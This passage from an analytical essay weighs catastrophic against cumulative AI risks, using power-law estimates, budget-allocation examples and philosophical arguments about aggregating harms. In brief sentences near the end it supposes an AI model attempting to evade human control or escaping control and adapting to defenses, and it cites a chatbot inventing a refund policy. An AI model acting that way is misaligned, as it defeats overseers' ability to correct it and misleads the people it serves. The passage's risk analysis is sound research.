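The idea of accumulative risk is hard to test because almost any harm can count as a step toward collapse. If nothing goes wrong for years, a supporter can say the damage is still building up. If AI leaves some governments weak and others too powerful, both outcomes would fit Bales's argument. Kulveit and colleagues include a simplified model in which wages rise and then collapse, so even rising wages would fit their account.

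Kasirzadeh sees no inherent reason to think accumulative risk is less plausible than decisive risk, and nobody can test either one directly. This is a reasonable reply to people who take only decisive risk seriously, but it isn't evidence for either kind of risk. She recommends building computer simulations, checking them against history, and monitoring how AI incidents combine over time. Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking labor's and AI's shares of national income and the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI makes, but they leave it to later research to determine which levels would be dangerous.

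Researchers can't test the whole chain, but they could test several of its links if they said in advance what would count against each.

| Link | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| AI makes workers less necessary | Labor's share of US income falls well below its usual 60 percent or so, most of all in industries that use AI heavily | The share holds steady, and displaced workers soon find similar pay |
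| Governments that need workers less also serve them less | Services and political rights decline where taxes on AI profits replace taxes on wages | Both survive several changes of government |
| Harms make one another worse | Places that lose jobs to AI later become more vulnerable to disinformation than similar places | No difference appears |
| Damage slows repair | Hospitals, banks and agencies take longer to recover from shocks of the same size | Recovery times stay the same or get shorter |

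The last link is the most important, and researchers could start testing it now. In the model above, the time needed to repair half the damage from a small shock rises from 4 years to 24 as the society approaches collapse. Ecologists have measured a similar slowdown in a lake before its food web changed abruptly. Governments could record how long hospitals take to restore normal service after comparable cyberattacks, although better backup systems might hide a decline elsewhere. If recovery times stayed short for a decade while AI use and AI harms both grew, the case for accumulative risk would be much weaker.

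### What accumulation would change

If harms do accumulate in this way, some work on middle-severity harms could also help prevent catastrophe, but only if it protected society's ability to recover. Correcting the tax assistant in the earlier example would save its users $30 million without making a collapse any less likely. Keeping hospitals running during a cyberattack, or helping displaced workers before they lose faith in elections, might reduce both kinds of risk.

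Even a tiny reduction in the risk of extinction could outweigh a program's direct benefits. Lowering that risk by one in a billion would save an expected eight of the eight billion people now alive. But nobody could measure a change that small, and supporters of almost any program could claim one. Supporters should therefore have to show that their program improves something measurable, such as recovery times, before they count preventing a catastrophe among its benefits.

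The early links have some support so far, but the last has none, so the case for acting on most middle-severity harms has to rest on the size of those harms. That may be enough for job loss. If AI cost 200,000 workers $10,000 each in a year, their total loss would be $2 billion, whether or not it threatened a government.

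## How to divide effort between catastrophic and cumulative risks

If effort on most middle-severity harms can be justified only by the size of those harms, anyone dividing a safety budget needs to compare that size with the expected harm from catastrophes. For harms that occur as separate events, the comparison depends mainly on how quickly events become rarer as they get larger.

### How quickly large events become rare

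Insurers often describe a hazard by the yearly rate of events above each size. *Pandemic risk* applies this method to influenza. If a pandemic of at least a certain severity has a 1 percent chance of happening each year, its return time is 100 years. For many hazards the rates roughly follow a power law, in which events above size *x* occur at a yearly rate of

*C* · *x*⁻ᵃ.

Here *C* is the rate of events of size 1 or more, such as accidents that kill at least one person, and *a* determines how quickly the rate falls as size increases. The rate of events close to size *x* is then *C* · *a* · *x*⁻ᵃ⁻¹. Multiplying this by *x* and adding up the results for all sizes from *m* to *M* gives the expected yearly harm from events in that range:

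*C* · *a*/(1 − *a*) · [*M*¹⁻ᵃ − *m*¹⁻ᵃ].

When *a* is 1, the expected harm is *C* · ln(*M*/*m*). An event ten times as large is ten times as rare, so every tenfold range of sizes contributes the same amount. When *a* is below 1, large events account for most of the harm because they aren't rare enough to offset their size, while small events account for most of it when *a* is above 1.

The table covers events that kill between one person and 10 billion, a round number slightly above the world's population.

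| Value of *a* | How much rarer a tenfold larger event is | Expected deaths from events under 10,000 | From 10,000 to 1 million | Over 1 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 6 times | 5% | 10% | 85% |
| 1 | 10 times | 40% | 20% | 40% |
| 1.2 | 16 times | 85% | 10% | 5% |

Events that kill fewer than 10,000 people include the whole middle range and a little more. They are a minor part of the problem if an event ten times larger is 6 times rarer, but nearly all of it if the larger event is 16 times rarer. Few people could say which number is closer to the truth for AI.

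When *a* is below 1, the result also depends heavily on *M*, the size of the largest possible event. If no AI disaster could kill more than 10 million people, events that kill fewer than 10,000 would supply 22 percent of expected deaths at *a* = 0.8, rather than 5 percent. Whether AI could cause human extinction therefore affects the share of expected deaths that comes from smaller events.

### Estimates from other hazards

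Researchers have estimated *a* for several older hazards. *Fat tailed distributions for deaths in conflicts and disasters* (2016) covers wars and natural disasters, and *A generalized aggregation-disintegration model for the frequency of severe terrorist attacks* (Clauset, 2009) covers terrorist attacks that killed at least ten people. In *Simplifying Cyber Cat(astrophe)s with Cyber Kittens*, Henderson, Solomko and colleagues (2026) used a language model to search cyber insurance claims from 2020 to 2024 and found over 150 incidents that hit more than one organization.

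| Hazard | Estimate of *a* |
|---|---|
| Earthquakes | 0.5 |
| Wars and other conflicts | 0.5 to 0.6 |
| Storms | 0.65 |
| Cyber incidents | 0.7 |
| Miscellaneous accidents | 0.8 |
| Terrorist attacks | 1.4 |

Most of these values are below 1, which favors concentrating on extremes. But no earthquake could kill 10 billion people, so the pattern has to stop somewhere, and the data don't show where. The cyber estimate counts insured victims because claims don't show an incident's full cost to the economy.

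Even with data on 150 incidents, the frequency of the largest ones is very uncertain. Henderson and colleagues estimated how often to expect an incident 100 times as large as the biggest in their data, which they put at about $200 billion. They repeated the calculation on 10,000 random resamplings of the incidents and got an average of once every 206 years, with a standard deviation of 621 years. A lognormal curve, which makes enormous losses much rarer, fitted the data about as well as a power law did.

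### Why AI records can't settle the question

The margin of error for *a* shrinks only with the square root of the number of events. If the true value were 1, estimates from 25 events would usually fall between 0.6 and 1.4. Narrowing that range to between 0.9 and 1.1 would take about 400 events with reliable death counts. *Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events* (2012) could draw on 994 attacks that each killed at least ten people, but those attacks were spread over 40 years.

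No such record exists for AI. The AI Incident Database has more than 1,600 entries, but they range from suspended accounts to air crashes, and many don't include a measured loss. *Your SaaS Is an Insurance Product* (2026) notes that there have been too few AI catastrophes to estimate how correlated customers' losses would be in a disaster, and concludes that insurers must borrow figures from similar events, such as cloud outages.

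Waiting for more data might not help much, because the hazard keeps changing. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) estimates that incidents per unit of AI use fell by about 80 percent between 2023 and 2025, though it considers the data too noisy for strong conclusions. The largest losses seem to have grown over a similar period. In 2022 an Air Canada chatbot invented a refund policy. In 2025 a Minnesota solar company sued Google, alleging that false claims in AI search results had cost it tens of millions of dollars in contracts. An estimate of *a* based on earlier incidents could already be out of date.

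Uncertainty about *a* shifts the balance toward catastrophic risks, however. Suppose a funder is 99 percent sure that *a* is 1.2 but allows a 1 percent chance that it is 0.8, with the same *C*. Expected deaths are 67 times higher in the unlikely case, so including it cuts the share of expected deaths from events that kill fewer than 10,000 people from 85 percent to 53 percent. A small chance of a heavy tail is enough to make extreme events important, but nobody can show whether that chance is 1 percent or 0.01 percent.

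### Harm that never becomes an event

The power law covers only harms that somebody could record as events. Even a complete list of American disasters would leave out smoking. Viscusi and Zeckhauser (2012) point out in *Addressing Catastrophic Risks* that smoking kills 400,000 Americans a year but doesn't count as a catastrophe, because the deaths come from many isolated risks. A natural disaster that killed as many people would count as a monumental catastrophe.

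The same omission could greatly distort a comparison of AI risks. Suppose ten AI accidents or attacks a year kill at least one person, and *a* is 0.8. The formula gives 3,960 expected deaths a year, of which only about 210 come from events that kill fewer than 10,000 people. Now suppose that bad medical advice from chatbots kills another 2,000 people a year, and nobody traces the deaths to AI. Counting them raises the share of expected deaths not caused by the larger events from 5 to 37 percent.

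Counting those 2,000 deaths as separate events of size 1 would multiply *C* by about 200 and wrongly imply 200 times as many disasters of every size. Analysts have to estimate cumulative harm separately, from data such as company records or health surveys, and add it to the total. The same goes for slow trends, once somebody has measured them.

### What average scores hide

Scores on the five-level severity scale can't replace this calculation, because each step up from "minor" multiplies the loss by at least 100 but adds only one point. Ranking risks by their average scores can put them in the wrong order.

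A risk that is certain to do substantial harm has an average severity score of 3. A risk with a 95 percent chance of minor harm and a 5 percent chance of catastrophe has a lower average score, 2.15. But if each severity level is valued at the bottom of its dollar range, the second risk has an expected loss of $5 billion, which is 5,000 times the first risk's $1 million.

Viscusi and Zeckhauser note that disaster deaths look orderly when charted on a logarithmic scale, where each step multiplies the number of deaths by ten, because the scale compresses the largest disasters. Averaging severity levels compresses them in much the same way. To avoid this, researchers can convert each level into dollars or deaths before averaging. The top five risks in the survey of AI experts, which had almost identical average scores, might then have very different averages.

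### Where the next dollar should go

Dividing money between risks requires knowing how much additional spending would reduce each risk, as well as how large each risk is. Viscusi and Zeckhauser state the usual economic rule, which is to reduce a risk until the cost of reducing it further equals the benefit. With a fixed budget, this means giving each additional dollar to whichever risk it would reduce the most. How much a dollar would reduce a risk depends on what is already being spent on it, because people usually take the cheapest and most effective measures first.

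Suppose AI gives terrorists a one in 10,000 chance each year of causing a pandemic that kills 10 million people, which is 1,000 expected deaths a year, and governments spend $1 billion a year on preventing it. Suppose also that bad advice from medical chatbots kills 100 people a year, and governments spend $10 million a year on preventing those deaths. For either risk, doubling the spending would cut the remaining deaths by 10 percent.

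Another $1 million would save 0.15 expected lives a year if spent on pandemics and 1.4 if spent on chatbots. The next dollar should go to chatbots, the smaller risk, because so little has been spent on them. This holds until spending on chatbots reaches about $74 million. At that point, deaths from bad advice would be down to 74 a year, and another $1 million would do equal good in either area.

At that point, spending on each risk is proportional to the deaths that remain. The rule of thumb that effort should match expected harm works in this example, but only because doubling the spending on either risk cuts its deaths by the same percentage. If doubling the spending on chatbots cut deaths by only 1 percent, the next $1 million would save 0.14 lives there and should go to pandemics instead.

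The result also depends on the probability of the pandemic. If that probability were one in 1,000 instead of one in 10,000, spending the next $1 million on pandemics would save slightly more expected lives. Experts often disagree about the probability of AI catastrophe by more than a factor of ten, so a funder has to take a position on their dispute.

### The case for putting extremes first

A society that spends too little on preventing chatbot accidents can notice the deaths and correct its mistake. Trout and colleagues describe a similar process in anesthesiology, where insurers and doctors pooled confidential malpractice claims, studied what had gone wrong and rewarded safer practice with lower premiums. The death rate among patients fell from one in 10,000 in the 1970s to one in 100,000 in the 1990s, partly because of this work. Doctors could learn from each failure because there were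 always more patients to treat. Human extinction would leave nobody to learn from it, and after a permanent loss of control over AI, people might be unable to act on what they had learned.

Extinction would also prevent future generations from being born. If humanity lasted another million years at its present size, with people living for 80 years, about 100 trillion more people would live. Cutting the risk of extinction by one in a billion would then save an expected 100,000 lives, compared with eight if we count only people alive today. Counting future people could reverse the result for *a* = 1.2, where events over a million deaths accounted for only 5 percent of the total. If the power law holds for even the largest events, and an event large enough to kill 8 billion people means extinction, extinction would account for about 96 percent of the expected loss.

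This is the strongest argument for prioritizing extreme risks and also one of the most disputed. Some philosophers deny that failing to create a person harms anyone. The calculation also extrapolates a power law, which nobody has tested for AI, to an event that has never happened.

The speed of AI progress is a more practical reason to start early. Trout and colleagues report that the length of tasks AI agents can complete on their own doubles about every four months. If that rate continued, agents could complete tasks 64 times as long as today's by the time a defense that took two years to build was ready. A company can often fix a chatbot's bad advice within months of finding the problem, but stockpiling protective equipment or replacing a power grid's software takes much longer.

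*Climate Endgame* makes a related argument about global warming. When nobody knows the probabilities, one option is the minimax rule, which ranks policies by their worst possible outcomes. Following it strictly would mean spending all the money on preventing extinction and none on ambulances, however unlikely extinction was. The rule makes more sense as a reason to study the worst cases, which costs far less than preparing for all of them. Research on "nuclear winter" in 1983, for instance, helped persuade people to act.

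### The case against

The probabilities behind these arguments are very sensitive to assumptions. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* includes a deliberately simple estimate of the chance that terrorists will cause human extinction. It sets the power-law parameter *a* to 0.5, based on studies of biological and chemical attacks, assumes one attack a year, and extends the power law to attacks that kill more than 5 billion people. If a tenth of those led to extinction, the risk would be about one in 700,000 a year. Changing *a* from 0.5 to 0.8, which is well within the spread for other hazards, reduces the risk by a factor of about 800.

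Expert judgment is the main alternative. *Extinction of the human species* points out that no similar species has gone extinct in a way that could guide estimates for humans. The review cites the philosopher Toby Ord, who put the total risk of existential catastrophe over the next century at about one in six. Ord presented his figures as subjective judgments that he hoped were roughly the right size. They may be reasonable, but a budget that relies on them could give far too much or far too little to catastrophic risks.

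Current victims, by contrast, are certain to exist. In the pandemic example, doubling the $1 billion budget would lower the yearly risk from one in 10,000 to nine in 100,000. In 99,999 years out of 100,000, the extra $1 billion would not change whether a pandemic happened. The same money could save many people from harms that happen every year, and governments could check whether it had done so.

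That objection goes too far if it rules out all spending on unlikely disasters. Most smoke detectors never detect a fire, and people are still right to buy them. But fire departments know how often houses burn, while estimates of the probability of an AI catastrophe are fragile. That is a good reason not to base the whole budget on one number, though it doesn't justify treating the risk as zero. A program has a stronger claim to funding if it addresses a specific way a catastrophe could happen and would still be worth its cost at a tenth of the estimated probability.

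### Can many small harms outweigh a grave one?

The calculations so far have added up harms to different people. On this approach, the tax assistant's $60 errors count as a single loss of $30 million, and preventing them might justify more effort than preventing one death. Some philosophers reject adding up harms across people in this way.

In *Philosophers and the World Cup*, Bertram (2006) quotes a well-known case from T. M. Scanlon's *What We Owe to Each Other*. Equipment has fallen on Jones's arm in a television station's transmitter room, and he is receiving extremely painful shocks. Rescuing him would interrupt the broadcast of a World Cup match for 15 minutes, and the match won't finish for an hour. Scanlon thinks we should rescue Jones at once, however many people are watching. Bertram doubts that most people share this view.

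Scanlon's answer follows from his theory, contractualism, which holds that an act is wrong if somebody could reasonably reject any principle that permits it. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, people can object to a principle only because of what it means for them as individuals. Each viewer can object to missing 15 minutes of soccer, while Jones can object to an hour of agony. Jones has the strongest objection because the viewers can't combine theirs.

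Norcross (1997), in *Comparing Harms*, argues that almost everyone accepts a series of steps which together imply that some number of headaches is worse than a death. One death is less bad than enough mutilations, and the comparisons continue through milder and milder injuries. One broken ankle is less bad than enough sprained ankles, and one sprained ankle is less bad than enough headaches. Anyone who rejects the conclusion must either find a step where no number of the slightly milder injuries could be worse, or deny that "worse than" carries over from one step to the next. Norcross adds that people sometimes accept higher speed limits, which save many drivers a little time but cause a few deaths.

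Norcross (1998), in *Great harms from small benefits grow*, reaches the same conclusion with an argument about risk. It is better for one person to die than for 5 million people each to face a one in a million chance of death, since about five of them would die. Most people would accept a one in a million risk of death to avoid a day-long headache. So 5 million headaches are worse than 5 million of these risks, which are worse than one death.

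Scanlon's approach also has trouble when the harms are equally grave. Suppose a lifeguard can save either five swimmers on one rock or one swimmer on another. Each of the six has the same objection to being left to drown, so a coin toss seems fair. Scanlon replies that a coin toss would treat the extra swimmers as if they weren't there, so the lifeguard should save the five. According to Zhang's *Individualist Theories and Interpersonal Aggregation* (2024), this reply hasn't persuaded the critics. Other philosophers let harms add up only if each is serious enough to compare with the gravest one. A million broken legs might then outweigh a death, while no number of headaches could. Norcross's series of small steps makes it hard to say where that line should fall.

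In *Contractualism and Intuitionism*, Scanlon (2025) concedes that his original formulation has serious problems. He also explains that contractualism lets us add up the effects of many people's actions when together they place a serious burden on each individual, as pollution can. A job applicant loses little if one employer's biased software rejects her, but if 50 employers use similar software, she could be out of work for a year. All of that harm falls on her, so she can object to all of it. Scanlon thinks that in such cases each person should both stop contributing to the harm and help establish a rule that others will follow.

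The dispute affects only some AI priorities. It matters for the taxpayers' $60 and for brief outages that inconvenience millions of people. It matters much less when a chatbot contributes to deaths, because each victim loses as much as a victim of a pandemic does. Contractualism also weakens part of the case for prioritizing extreme risks. People who never exist can't object to anything, so a contractualist has trouble counting the 100 trillion future lives. But people alive today would still have a very strong objection to a policy that risked killing them.

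### Measures that could serve both aims

A funder who doesn't know *a* can look for measures that work on events of every size. If better backup systems halved the damage from every AI failure, they would halve the expected harm from those failures whatever the value of *a*. Preventing only events that kill more than 10,000 people would remove 95 percent of expected deaths at *a* = 0.8 but only 15 percent at *a* = 1.2.

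In the TIME essay *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, Brauner and Chan (2023) argued that present harms and extinction risk share a "common core". They had helped organize the extinction statement that year and were answering critics who called it a distraction. One shared cause, in their view, is that developers can't make AI systems reliably do what they intend. They cite software meant to direct care to the sickest patients that used past health spending as a measure of need. Hospitals had spent less on Black patients, so the software underestimated their needs. The other cause, they argue, is competition combined with weak accountability, which rewards companies for releasing systems before testing them properly.

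Proposed measures include public oversight of computing power and data, independent audits, human control over critical decisions, and more funding for safety relative to making AI more capable. Of these, audits are the best example of a measure that can address both cumulative and catastrophic risks. A law that gives outside experts access to a company's models and records could help them find both biased decisions and attempts by a model to evade human control, although each search would need its own tests and specialists.

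Oversight of computing power is less convincing as a measure against both kinds of risk. The Dutch tax authority's risk model didn't need a giant data center, so monitoring large training runs wouldn't have revealed it. Making models more reliable also does little to prevent fraud, where the software does what the criminal wants. Brauner and Chan acknowledge that work on present harms and work on extinction sometimes differ. Their argument is strongest for accidents and rushed releases.

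The nuclear industry provides some evidence that learning from smaller failures can prevent larger ones. Trout and colleagues recount that after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, American plant operators created an institute to inspect one another's plants, accredit training and pool incident reports. Serious incidents such as partial core melts then declined sharply, though other changes may have contributed. For AI, Trout and colleagues recommend mandatory disclosure of severe incidents, a shared database and better tracking of how many customers depend on the same model. That tracking would help insurers anticipate correlated failures.

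A broader program relies on resilience, the ability to withstand harm and recover from it. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan announced a research organization, STABL, to work on institutional reform and resilience. They favor several defenses, of which alignment is only one, and call resilience the most neglected. They expect AI to keep improving quickly but think how quickly society changes depends more on how fast people and organizations adapt.

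The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, by Kapoor and Narayanan, gives examples of defenses that would work whether or not an attacker had used AI. Governments could help schools, hospitals and small agencies use AI to find flaws in their software, and pay outside experts who report flaws. To make biological attacks harder, they could screen orders for synthetic DNA and track dangerous materials.

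The cybersecurity proposals address both catastrophic and cumulative risks well. The same repairs could protect a clinic from a $50,000 theft and stop an attack that would spread through a hospital system. Large banks already spend heavily on this work, so it is more neglected at the clinic. Screening DNA orders is mainly a defense against catastrophe and would not help a lonely chatbot user. If accumulative risk is real, measures that help institutions recover faster would have an additional benefit.

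Resilience also has limits. A society can't recover from extinction, and resilience might not be enough against an AI system that had escaped control and could adapt to each new defense. Resilience takes time to build, and Kapoor and Narayanan admit that it requires many agencies and organizations to cooperate, which the US government does poorly. They suspect this is one reason officials prefer to restrict AI companies, since the executive branch can do that alone.

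### Where the aims still compete

The two priorities conflict most clearly over access to powerful models. Someone mainly worried about a pandemic may want to keep a model with dangerous biological skills away from the public, even if doctors and researchers lose a useful tool. Kapoor and Narayanan warn that such restrictions depend on a single barrier, which may last only a few months before a freely available model catches up. Restrictions can also deprive small organizations of tools for finding their own security flaws. A delay of a few months may still be valuable if defenders use it to repair software, but much less so if they need years to prepare for an engineered disease.

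Private insurance could shift effort toward middle-severity harms. Trout and colleagues expect insurers to offer limited cover for AI catastrophes that cost less than about $50 billion and almost none for larger ones. Insurers have a financial reason to prevent losses they cover but much less reason to prevent disasters their policies exclude, so governments or AI developers would have to pay to prevent those.

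Money and specialists are limited too. An expert in disease outbreaks can't easily switch to studying emotional dependence on chatbots, and a study of chatbot users won't make a pandemic less likely. A single program that has to do both kinds of work will probably favor frequent harms, because progress on them is easier to show. Viscusi and Zeckhauser give the example of a government that cuts the chance of a major terrorist attack over a decade from 10 percent to 5 percent. That would be a great achievement, but in most decades no attack would have happened anyway, so voters couldn't tell whether the policy had worked. A program that halves the number of people harmed by medical chatbots can publish the figures within a year. Separate budgets would keep work on catastrophes from losing funding because its results are hard to see, and would keep the chatbot program's money from being moved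 to catastrophes after an alarming forecast.
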